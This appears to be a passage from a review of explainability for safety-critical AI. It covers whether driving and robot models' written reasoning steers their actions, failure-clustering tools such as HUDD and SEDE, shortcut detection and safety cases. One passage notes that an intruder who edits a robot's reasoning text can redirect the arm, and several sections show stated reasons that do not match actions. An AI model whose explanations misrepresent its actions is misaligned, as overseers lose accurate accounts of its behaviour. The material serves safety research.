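Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. This is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but the effect of blanking the cameras is a harsh standard for judging Alpamayo-1.5. A car that followed a reversed instruction to edge around a truck would need to move only a metre or two. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its trajectory by 2.1 metres on average, which is a large shift where lanes are about 3.5 metres wide.

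The researchers also tested whether the stated reasoning changes when the scene does. They erased the object that each model's reasoning had named from the images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one Alpamayo-1.5 example, the text changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

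An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removed inputs during training instead. According to Manalu and colleagues, it found that driving models could still plan well when trained without written reasoning or even without images, but did worse without the text supplied as input. This can be consistent with the large effect of blanking the cameras, because a model trained without images can learn to predict a typical path from its other inputs, whereas a model trained with images has learned to use them and does worse when they are removed. The earlier result mainly shows that a high score for matching recorded driving doesn't prove that the reasoning, or even the camera, contributed anything.

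### When the words do steer the robot

Written reasoning had a much larger effect on a robot arm. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a few sentences of reasoning before each batch of ten movements. The ten simulated tabletop tasks all took place in the same scene, so the camera image didn't reveal which task the robot should do. The researchers swapped the names of objects in this reasoning, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", for example.

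| Operator's instruction | Robot's reasoning | Success compared with clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Corrupted | 20.8 points lower |
| Corrupted | Written from the corrupted instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Corrupted | Replaced with the reasoning for the correct instruction | 38.0 points lower |

Each row covers 600 runs. In one run with a correct instruction and corrupted reasoning, the robot picked up the cream cheese box instead of turning on the stove.

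The last two rows are the most informative because the robot received the same wrong instruction in both. Correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The image was consistent with all ten tasks and the instruction named the wrong object, so the robot could get the correct goal only from the reasoning. This is direct evidence that the words affected the action. However, the recovery was smaller than the researchers had predicted, which was to within 5 to 15 points of the clean runs.

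Trinh and colleagues chose these tasks because language alone determines the goal. Corrupting the reasoning did less damage in the three other groups of tasks they looked at, where the scene reveals more of the goal. This may help explain the weaker effects in driving, where the road layout, traffic lights and other vehicles determine much of what a car should do.

The effect also varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot model called GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task it was instructed to do.

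When a robot's written reasoning strongly affects its movements, an operator can correct the robot by editing that reasoning. In earlier work by Zawalski and colleagues, which Trinh and colleagues also describe, rewriting a robot's reasoning in line with human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. But an intruder who can alter the text can also redirect the arm without touching the robot or its camera. A model whose reasoning doesn't affect its actions doesn't have this weakness, but operators can't use its reasoning to control it either.

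*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a simpler test, which makes a robot model act after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how far the action is from the one it produces after all of them. A large difference suggests that the action depends on the missing steps. The difference was notably small when the model did no reasoning at all, probably because the developers had built it from a model that acted without reasoning. This test can't show whether the action depends on what the text means or only on the text being there, and the results for AutoVLA show how misleading that can be.

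### Why agreement is not enough

Checking whether a car goes in the direction given in its text is much easier than editing the text. For scenes in which a model's unedited reasoning gave a definite left or right direction, Manalu and colleagues checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model | Driving data | Trajectories that matched the stated direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
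| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

By this measure, AutoVLA's words predict its movements well, while Alpamayo's predict its movements about as well as chance. The order was reversed in the editing experiments, where changing the decision in the text had a much smaller effect on AutoVLA than on Alpamayo-1.5.

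AutoVLA's words and trajectories probably agree because they have a common cause. If the navigation instruction is to turn left, it can lead the model to write "turn left" and separately lead it to produce a trajectory that turns left. The words and the trajectory will then match every time, even if changing the words would have no effect on the car.

Alpamayo's poor result may be partly due to the test. Alpamayo's reasoning often concerns small movements within a lane, such as edging right past a barrier. If the road bends left, the trajectory can end on the left even though the car edged right. The test is fairer to a model whose text mostly describes turns at junctions. Even so, someone reading only Alpamayo's text would have had almost no idea which side the car would end up on.

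Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. They propose five comparisons: the scene description with the images, the justification with the description, the decision with the justification, the trajectory with the decision, and the trajectory with the justification. They prove that a model that is faithful in their strict sense would pass all five checks if the checker were perfect. But a model can also pass every check while computing its action without using the text, so failing a check is more informative than passing one. If the stated decision is a left turn and the car turns right, the text was not an accurate account of the action, however the network computed it.

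To test whether better driving goes together with better reasoning, an annotator compared the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples. One version was from before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, and the other was from after it. The later version's trajectories were often closer to the human driver's even where its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement must have come from something other than better reasoning.

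*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 13 models answer questions about driving scenes with how accurate their trajectories are. The 7,285 questions are about which things in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for example, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only if she stepped out, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, against 45.8% for random guessing. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (*r* = −0.1). The model with the most accurate trajectories, UniDrive-VLA, came seventh on the questions.

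This result means that a model can explain traffic well without driving well. It doesn't show whether any particular model's reasons match its actions. Chembu and colleagues tested that on a single scene by replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that prescribed conflicting behaviour, and its trajectory did not change. Manalu and colleagues found that the trajectory did change on average across 349 driving events, which is much stronger evidence.

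Chembu and colleagues also asked for trajectories under hypothetical changes, such as a red light where the real one was green. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. They count this as a failure to connect language with action. But the images still showed the real scene, and a car should arguably follow its cameras over a sentence describing a hypothetical light.

### Training models to be consistent

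Developers have trained models to make their words and actions agree, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several methods. SimLingo is trained on simulated alternative futures so that different instructions lead to different trajectories. CF-VLA revises its planned manoeuvre after reasoning about the consequences. DriveMA writes a brief decision before the trajectory and is rewarded when the two agree. Alpamayo's training also includes a reward for consistency between reasoning and action.

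Manalu and colleagues tested two Alpamayo models that share an architecture, but only the later one, Alpamayo-1.5, had gone through reinforcement learning. Comparing them gives a rough indication of what that training changed. The text had more influence on the trajectory in the later model, where negating the stated decision moved the trajectory by 0.60 metres, compared with 0.10 metres in the earlier one. But the text did not describe the trajectory any better, as the share of trajectories that matched the stated direction went from 49% to 46%.

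Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, a second model that scores how well the parts of the reasoning fit the scene and each other, and used its scores as a reward. They report that this improved faithfulness by 4% compared with the leading method for aligning reasoning with action, and by 18% compared with training on trajectory error alone. Faithfulness here means consistency, which by their own argument a model could achieve even if its actions didn't depend on the text. A more persuasive result comes from artificially edited images of rare situations, such as a fallen tree in the lane. Their model responded 1.6 times as strongly to the changes as a leading existing model. This test measures behaviour with and without the supposed cause, so a model can't do well just by writing more consistent reasoning.

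Rewarding consistency may also make a model's reasoning worse. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general models they were built from. On their questions, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower than its base model. OpenREAD, whose reward marks its answers separately from its trajectory, scored only 2.3 points lower than its own base model. They suggest that a consistency reward ties the reasoning to typical movements and penalises correct reasoning about unusual ones. They based this hypothesis on three models and did not retrain any of them with a different reward. Alpamayo-1.5's score of 36.9% is also below chance. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the drop may reflect trouble with the question format.

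A method can also make a model's reasons match its actions by fitting the reasons to the actions. *dVLM-AD* (2025) describes a driving model that fills in a fixed template containing both its reasoning and its action, refining each in light of the other. The paper reports that reasoning and action match more reliably on two driving data sets. But if a later part of the template can change an earlier part, the model may settle on an action and then adjust the reason to suit it.

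*Commit2Drive* points out that all this training only encourages consistency, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based components outside the model. *GRAVA* (2026) describes a model that writes its reasoning and then a compact planner action, which a fixed procedure converts into a trajectory. Anyone who can read the planner action therefore knows where the car will try to go. The reasoning is not guaranteed to match the planner action, because the network has to learn the step between them. The model could still write about a pedestrian and then produce a braking action because of glare.

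## Explanations that help engineers find faults before use

Saliency maps and written reasons can both be wrong about what a network computed, but engineers can still use them during development because they have time to test them. A wrong explanation might only waste a few days of an engineer's work, but a driver may act on it immediately.

### From failed tests to a safer system

For the car that braked late for the man with the handcart, fault-finding would go roughly like this:

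1. Engineers run the camera software on labelled pictures and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. They produce an explanation for each failure, such as a saliency map.
3. They group the failures that seem to have the same cause.
4. They name the hazardous condition, for example "person partly hidden by a large object at dusk".
5. They change the training data, the model or the conditions in which the car may drive.
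6. They retest on new pictures and check that nothing else has got worse.

Only the fifth step makes anyone safer. Engineers who stopped after the fourth would know which people the car was likely to hit, but they would not have reduced the danger. The explanation helps by directing the change, so a fair measure of its value compares the result with what engineers achieve through the same effort without it.

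The road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 already require developers to identify unsafe situations and design countermeasures, as *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) points out. High test accuracy is not enough to show that a deep neural network (DNN) is safe, because the test set may contain few examples of a dangerous situation. One simulator used in the paper rarely drew heads turned fully to the side, so a network that failed on those images could still score very well overall.

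### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

Fahmy and colleagues developed a method called HUDD with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring drivers. HUDD sorts the pictures that a network got wrong into groups that probably share a cause. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the network's output score backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron, or computing unit, divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much they contributed:

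$$R_i=\sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_j z_{jk}}\,R_k$$

*R*ₖ is the relevance of neuron *k*, *R*ᵢ is the relevance of neuron *i* in the previous layer, and *z*ᵢₖ is how much *i* contributed to *k*. The sum over *j* covers every neuron in the same layer as *i*.

A saliency map scores pixels, but HUDD compares scores for neurons inside the network, which tend to be less affected by irrelevant details such as the background. HUDD measures how much these scores differ between every pair of failure pictures. It starts with each picture in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups, using a rule of thumb to choose how many to keep. After doing this for each layer, it selects the layer with the most tightly packed groups.

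One of the networks classified a driver's gaze into eight directions. In some of its failure groups, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another group showed eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no label. More training pictures could help with the boundary cases, but the engineers would have to add a label for the straight-ahead gaze. *HUDD* (2022), which presents the software tool, adds that the groups may suggest a change of hardware, such as a second camera at a different angle.

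The gaze network made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups. An engineer who looked at five pictures from each group would see 80 pictures, or 1.5% of those the network got wrong. For the six networks in the study, this share ranged from 1.5% to 23%. The researchers did not test how much time this saves engineers, or whether engineers correctly identify the causes of the errors.

The researchers checked whether the groups corresponded to plausible causes. Four of the networks used simulated pictures with known settings, such as the angle of the head. For three of these networks, the researchers could list values likely to cause errors, and they counted how many groups were concentrated near one of those values. They found that 87% of groups were for gaze direction, 88% for head position and 57% for detecting closed eyes. Two head-position groups matched nothing on the list, but the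 faces in both had visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training pictures. Grouping failures can therefore help engineers notice a cause that nobody had listed.

HUDD's heatmaps may not be fully faithful to the network. In linear layers, HUDD's calculation counts only positive weights, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that methods which add up only positive contributions can be insensitive to a network's later layers. The groups can still be useful, because engineers can check what the pictures have in common.

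Heatmaps may not be necessary for this step. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) describes a successor to HUDD that groups failures by features extracted from the images. According to the paper, comparing heatmaps can take a lot of computation when layers have thousands of neurons and there are hundreds of failures. If groups made without heatmaps are as good, the benefit comes from the grouping rather than the explanation.

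HUDD can also choose pictures for retraining. Engineers gather a large pool of new pictures, and HUDD picks those whose heatmaps are closest to the failure groups. The engineers label only these and add them to the original training data. For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues retrained the same networks on pictures drawn at random from the pool, with the same limit on labelling.

| Network's task | Accuracy before | Retrained with HUDD | Retrained with the best alternative |
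| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| Closed eyes | 88.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| Head position | 44.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

Most of the improvement came from having more pictures. HUDD's advantage over the best alternative was only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and even that may be overstated, because the researchers formed the groups from failures on the test set and then measured accuracy on the same test set. This gave HUDD information about the test that the alternatives lacked. The table also does not show how much engineers learn from the groups, because the retraining does not require anyone to look at them.

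### Describing the dangerous scene

With HUDD, the engineer still has to spot what the pictures in a group have in common. An engineer might notice that all the heads are turned left but miss that the light also comes from a particular angle. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) address this in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*. Their method, SEDE, takes real photographs that the network got wrong, the network itself, and a simulator that draws heads from settings such as head angle and lamp position. Its output is a rule stating which settings make the network fail, together with new pictures for retraining. It works as follows:

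1. HUDD sorts the photographs into groups.
2. For each group, an evolutionary search repeatedly combines and alters the simulator's settings. It looks for a varied set of simulated pictures whose heatmaps fall within the group.
3. Further searches look for similar pictures that the network gets wrong and, close to each of those, a picture that it gets right.
4. A rule-learning program finds the settings that separate the wrong pictures from the right ones.
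5. The simulator draws new pictures that fit the rule, and the engineers use them to retrain the network.

One rule, for example, is that the network fails if the driver's head is turned more than about 50 degrees, or if it is tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30. Engineers can use such a rule to estimate how often these head positions will occur on the road, which they need to know to assess the risk. They could also use it to set an operating limit, such as having a drowsiness alarm report that it is unavailable when the driver's head is in one of these positions.

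Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks, two for head position and one for facial landmarks (points such as the corners of the mouth). HUDD produced 31 groups of failures, and SEDE found rules for 26 of them. The simulator could not reproduce four of the others. For the remaining group, the search found no pictures that made the network fail, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

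The researchers then generated 500 pictures from each rule. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate on these than on random simulated pictures. In one case, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 6.2%. So the rules describe conditions in which the networks fail in simulation. To see whether the rules also help with real photographs, the researchers retrained the networks and tested them on some.

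| Network and simulator | Accuracy before | Retrained with SEDE | Retrained with HUDD | Retrained with random pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial landmarks, simpler simulator | 80.1% | 86.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| Head position, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| Head position, more realistic simulator | 51.0% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 55.6% |

The second row shows why engineers have to retest. HUDD and SEDE started from the same groups of failures, but retraining with HUDD made the network 5.9 points less accurate, while SEDE made it 4.5 points more accurate. The difference came from the new pictures used for retraining. HUDD had to choose from randomly simulated ones, and Fahmy and colleagues think the simpler simulator rarely produced the dangerous conditions by chance.

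These gains would probably be smaller in a real car. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers retrained every network three times and kept the version that did best on the test photographs, which favours all the retrained networks over the original. The photographs used to test head position were also all of one person. SEDE is slow too. Its searches took an average of 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more realistic one. Even after the largest improvement, the network got about three in ten photographs wrong, which is far too many for a system that has to notice when a driver looks away from the road.

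### When a low average score is misleading

Engineers can also use attributions to decide which inputs a system needs. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study by Cui and others of a program that makes one car follow another. Its five inputs were the distance to the car in front and two velocity components for each car, apparently forward and sideways. The program could slow down, keep its speed or speed up, and was rewarded during training for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision. The researchers used SHAP to measure how much each input influenced these decisions and to simplify the set of inputs.

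The two sideways velocities are the obvious candidates for removal, because cars in the same lane seldom move sideways. Fewer inputs would make the program easier to test and less exposed to sensor noise. But an input with a low average score can still determine what happens in a rare emergency.

Suppose engineers average each input's contribution to the decision to brake over 10,000 moments of driving. In ten of those moments, the car in front swerves to avoid a stopped lorry, and its sideways velocity contributes 0.8. Sideways velocity contributes nothing the rest of the time, so its average score is 0.0008. If forward velocity contributes 0.2 at every moment, its average is 250 times higher. An engineer who ranked the inputs by these averages would put sideways velocity near the bottom, although it may be the first sign that something is blocking the lane.

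The score could also be low because the program never learned to use the input. If the training included no swerving cars, sideways velocity might score zero even during a swerve. The engineer should then add swerves to the training instead of removing the input.

To check whether an input is safe to remove, engineers could look separately at its importance scores in dangerous situations. They could then train the driving program with and without the input and compare how often each version crashes when the car ahead swerves. The crash rates matter more because the scores describe only the existing program.

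### Finding faults that nobody suspects

A network can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network meant to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that another network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. These examples suggest that explanations are a good way to find shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence if the researchers already suspected the cue.

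Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to somebody who doesn't suspect it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every picture of one class. To check whether a network used the cue, they added it to pictures from other classes and counted how often the output switched to the cue's class. They labelled a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% for every cue.

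The researchers then compared explanations from the faulty and sound networks. When an X-ray contained the tag, attribution maps from the faulty bone-age network matched a map of the tag alone fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from the sound network also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that network ignored the tag. An engineer could easily reject a good model because of its map. Blur was much harder to detect, with scores of only 0.13 to 0.21 even when it was present and the researchers knew where to look.

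On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and sound networks. But these X-rays had no tag for the maps to highlight, and an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept, such as "hospital tag". The user defines the concept with example pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps. But it did not reliably detect blur, and its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not show when a network was using a hidden cue.

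In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a gradient map averaged over noisy copies of the picture.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
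| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning, and that only TCAV led people with a warning to reject the faulty network. The explanations may still have had some effect, because people without a warning who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty network a 3 and the sound one a 4. That difference is a reason to investigate further, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from putting the network into service. About half the participants had never trained a machine-learning model, so they were not a sample of safety engineers.

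*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a single measure for every type of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had used an image-similarity score for attribution maps and a statistical test for TCAV, so the methods are hard to rank against each other. But even if a statistical measure can distinguish explanations of faulty networks from those of sound ones, a person looking at one network may not know what is wrong with it.

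HUDD starts from failures, and it probably found the white teeth because they had caused some. A shortcut that also works on the test set causes no failures there. If every tagged X-ray in the test set comes from a child before puberty, a network that relies on the tag will get them all right, and HUDD will have nothing to group. Engineers therefore need test pictures where the shortcut is likely to fail, for instance from another hospital or, for a car, another city. Once they suspect a particular cue, they can add it to ordinary pictures and count how often the output changes, which requires no explanation.

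## Explanations as evidence that a system is safe enough to use

Once engineers have corrected the faults they can find, someone who didn't build the system has to decide whether it may go into service. This person, usually a regulator, an independent assessor or a manager, can't repeat all the developers' work, so the developers present a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at dusk at speeds up to 50 km/h. The evidence might be the results of 10,000 braking tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the tests included enough people partly hidden by carts, prams and parked vans. Without the argument, an assessor can't tell whether any of the tests resembled the scene with the handcart.

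Developers usually split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, where rectangles are claims, circles are evidence, and diamonds mark unfinished branches, which helps an assessor see what is missing.

An explanation can be evidence about the model, for example that the car's detector responds to people and not to the kerb behind them, but only if the explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation can also help support a claim about people, for example that a remote supervisor can tell from the display when the car has missed somebody. Developers then also need to test that claim in an experiment with supervisors.

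### A safety case for a ventilator model

Jia and colleagues developed part of a safety case for a model that, like the ventilator networks described earlier, predicts when a patient can come off the machine. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, while leaving it in too long causes more discomfort and raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction of readiness is timely, but it doesn't specify how many early removals or hours of delay are acceptable, so it is hard to say what test result would fail it.

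The researchers compared six types of model on the same hospital records using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above a randomly chosen patient who isn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
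| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.748 |

They chose the convolutional network for its performance and accepted that they would need post hoc explanations. If readability had mattered more, they would have chosen logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. A single decision tree did better than both the ordinary neural network and the random forest, so opaque models did not always perform better.

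The AUC does not show how many patients would have their breathing tubes removed too early, because that depends on the score at which staff decide to act. It is also used here to compare models, and a model can outperform five others without being safe enough.

### Which patients should the network learn from?

Jia and colleagues first use explanations in the safety case at the training stage. Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours of its removal. Staff may have removed it too early, so a network trained on these records might learn to repeat the mistake. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without them, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed removals correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the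 ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

To find out which training records had affected this prediction, they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a record without retraining the network:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is a training record, *z*_test is the test patient, and *L* is the network's error on a record. ∇*L* describes how that error responds to small changes in the network's weights, and *H* describes how the average training error curves around the trained weights. The result is the rate at which the error on the test patient changes as the training record counts for slightly more in training. A positive value means the record makes this prediction worse.

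Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients who had needed the tube reinserted. Among the most influential records from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded these patients and continued with the first network.

This may have been the right decision, but one test patient is weak evidence for it. Twelve of the 15 harmful records came from other patients, and the second network may have been right about some of the other patients the two networks disagreed about. Both networks already existed, so counting which was right more often when they disagreed would have been a more direct test. The hospital will also treat patients whose tube removal would fail, so the test data should include such patients even if the training data don't.

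Influence functions are probably more useful when nobody suspects a particular group. Experts can't recheck every record in a large data set, but they can check the few that most affected a wrong prediction, some of which may be mislabeled.

### Does the network use sensible clinical evidence?

The next claim is that the network's predictions rely on valid clinical factors. Jia and colleagues supported it with DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each neuron with its activity for a reference input. Their reference was an imaginary patient with the lowest value in the data for every feature. They ranked the features by each feature's average score over the whole data set.

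The five highest-ranked factors were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode, the peak pressure as the patient breathes in, and the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath (PEEP). After comparing this ranking with a published weaning checklist and consulting clinicians, the researchers concluded that it matched clinical knowledge. They preferred a ranking to a set of if-then rules because clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules.

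But a ranking by importance doesn't show the direction of an effect. A network that wrongly treated deep sedation as a sign of readiness might also rank sedation first. The ventilator's mode raises a different problem, because staff set it. If they tend to change the mode once they think a patient is nearly ready, the network could score well by detecting their decision. Clinicians would find its ranking sensible, although the prediction would mostly repeat what the staff already believed. Retraining the network without the ventilator's mode would show how much it depends on this information.

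### How much has to change before the prediction flips?

Jia and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to assess robustness, which here means that small changes in the input don't change the prediction. For a patient *x* and a model *f*, one can write the distance to the nearest counterfactual as:

$$r(x)=\min_{x'}\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

A larger distance means the patient's data must change more to flip the prediction. The researchers suggest measuring straight-line distance, but their worked example counts how many features change.

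In the example, the network predicted that a 78-year-old woman should stay on the ventilator. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. A program called DiCE produced three altered versions of her data for which the network made the opposite prediction. The breathing trial in the table tests whether a patient can cope with little or no help from the ventilator.

| Feature | Actual patient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
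| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEEP setting | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/ASSIST/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Oxygen in supplied air | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Number of other features changed | – | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Network's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues consider the network robust for this patient because the smallest change involves five of its 25 features. They add that one patient is not enough to show that it is robust in general.

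Five may not be the true minimum even for her, because DiCE searches for counterfactuals without proving that there are no closer ones. The first three features in the table change in every version, and the other two changes in version 3 are small. Her oxygen saturation falls from 98 to 96, and the volume of each breath rises from 541 to 560. Changing the first three features alone might therefore flip the prediction, which could be checked by running the network once more with only those changes.

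In versions 1 and 3, the network predicts that the woman is ready while she is still receiving pure oxygen, but clinicians usually want a patient to manage on much less, often 40% to 50%, before they remove the tube. The network may give too much weight to the completed breathing trial, or DiCE may have combined values that don't occur together in real patients. An assessor who looked only at the number of changed features would miss this possible safety problem.

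A large distance is also not always good, because a network that never changed its prediction would be perfectly robust but would leave every patient on the ventilator.

### What the explanations support

The table summarises the main branches of the resulting safety case.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data are suitable | None given | Unfinished |
| The choice of model weighed performance against explainability | Comparison of AUCs | Supported |
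| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported |
| The software is correct and gives repeatable results | None given | Unfinished |
| The network performs well | Comparison of AUCs | Supported |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The network relies on valid clinical factors | Feature ranking, checklist and clinicians' opinions | Supported |

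Explanations are evidence for three of the seven claims, and none of the three is about how often the network makes a dangerous mistake. Jia and colleagues don't think the case justifies using the network in a hospital, and note that developers will often also need clinical trials and regulatory approval. They also see no role for explanations in showing that the software is correct, which developers can do with established methods such as checking the code for bugs and measuring how much of it the tests run.

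Researchers also have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, which makes it hard to justify choosing DeepLIFT or DiCE over an alternative.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes what a model does, and somebody still has to judge whether that is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues trace this judgement back to developers' decisions. The developers of a car, for instance, may accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer pedestrians. They have to justify that choice themselves, although an explanation can show its consequences.

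Jia and colleagues also sketch a way to combine aspects of safety in a hexagon, with one axis each for performance, data management, the human-machine interface, robustness, explainability and other safety controls. They treat the hexagon's area as a rough indication of safety, which they describe as a heuristic. Using the area as a score would be risky, because a system with no robustness and full marks on everything else would still have two-thirds of the maximum area. Good explanations could then appear to make up for a dangerous weakness.

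### The York pattern for interpretability

Ward and Habli (2020), from the University of York, offer a reusable template in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. Its main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Developers first state why they need interpretability, and then fill in an argument with three parts:

- **Right method:** the explanation gives the kind of information needed and is faithful enough for the purpose.
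- **Right context:** the right people receive it, at the right time and in the place where they work.
- **Right format:** the people who receive it can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of the different tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. The method is to show clinicians the map, which resembles an intermediate step in their own work. The context is the eye clinic, where clinicians receive a map with each diagnosis. The format suits them because they already know how to read such maps.

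This arrangement has an advantage over the driving models whose trajectories can bypass their written reasoning. The second network works from the map, so a clinician who spots mislabelled tissue has found an error that could affect the diagnosis. Ward and Habli call the method faithful because the system actually works in these two steps. But the map doesn't show why the first network labelled an area as it did, or which parts of the map determined the diagnosis. If the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, clinicians can notice only by working out the diagnosis themselves.

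Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead people, for example because a small change in the input may produce a different explanation. They also recommend updating the safety case throughout development, since explanations at a later stage may reveal flaws that developers can correct in the next version.

The pattern has no separate branch for whether the recipient can act effectively on the information. This is reasonable for a template about interpretability, but developers would have to add one before claiming that a display makes a car safer.

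### Should validation carry the weight?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show which area mattered to a network, but not whether the network used that area sensibly. Doctors tend to assume that it used the same features they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues prefer thorough validation with different groups of patients. They compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors have long prescribed because there is evidence that it works, although its mechanism is only partly understood. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model.

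One reply is that a model's performance is less stable than a drug's. Paracetamol is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's inputs can vary with equipment, patients and record-keeping, and its developers may update it. Validation in one hospital can therefore miss a problem that appears in another. An explanation of what the model relies on can suggest which hospitals to test it in next.

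Rare failures are another difficulty for validation. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

For an assessor to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the system has to pass about 30,000 tests without a failure. Developers may not be able to collect that many realistic emergencies, so they need a way to decide which situations to test.

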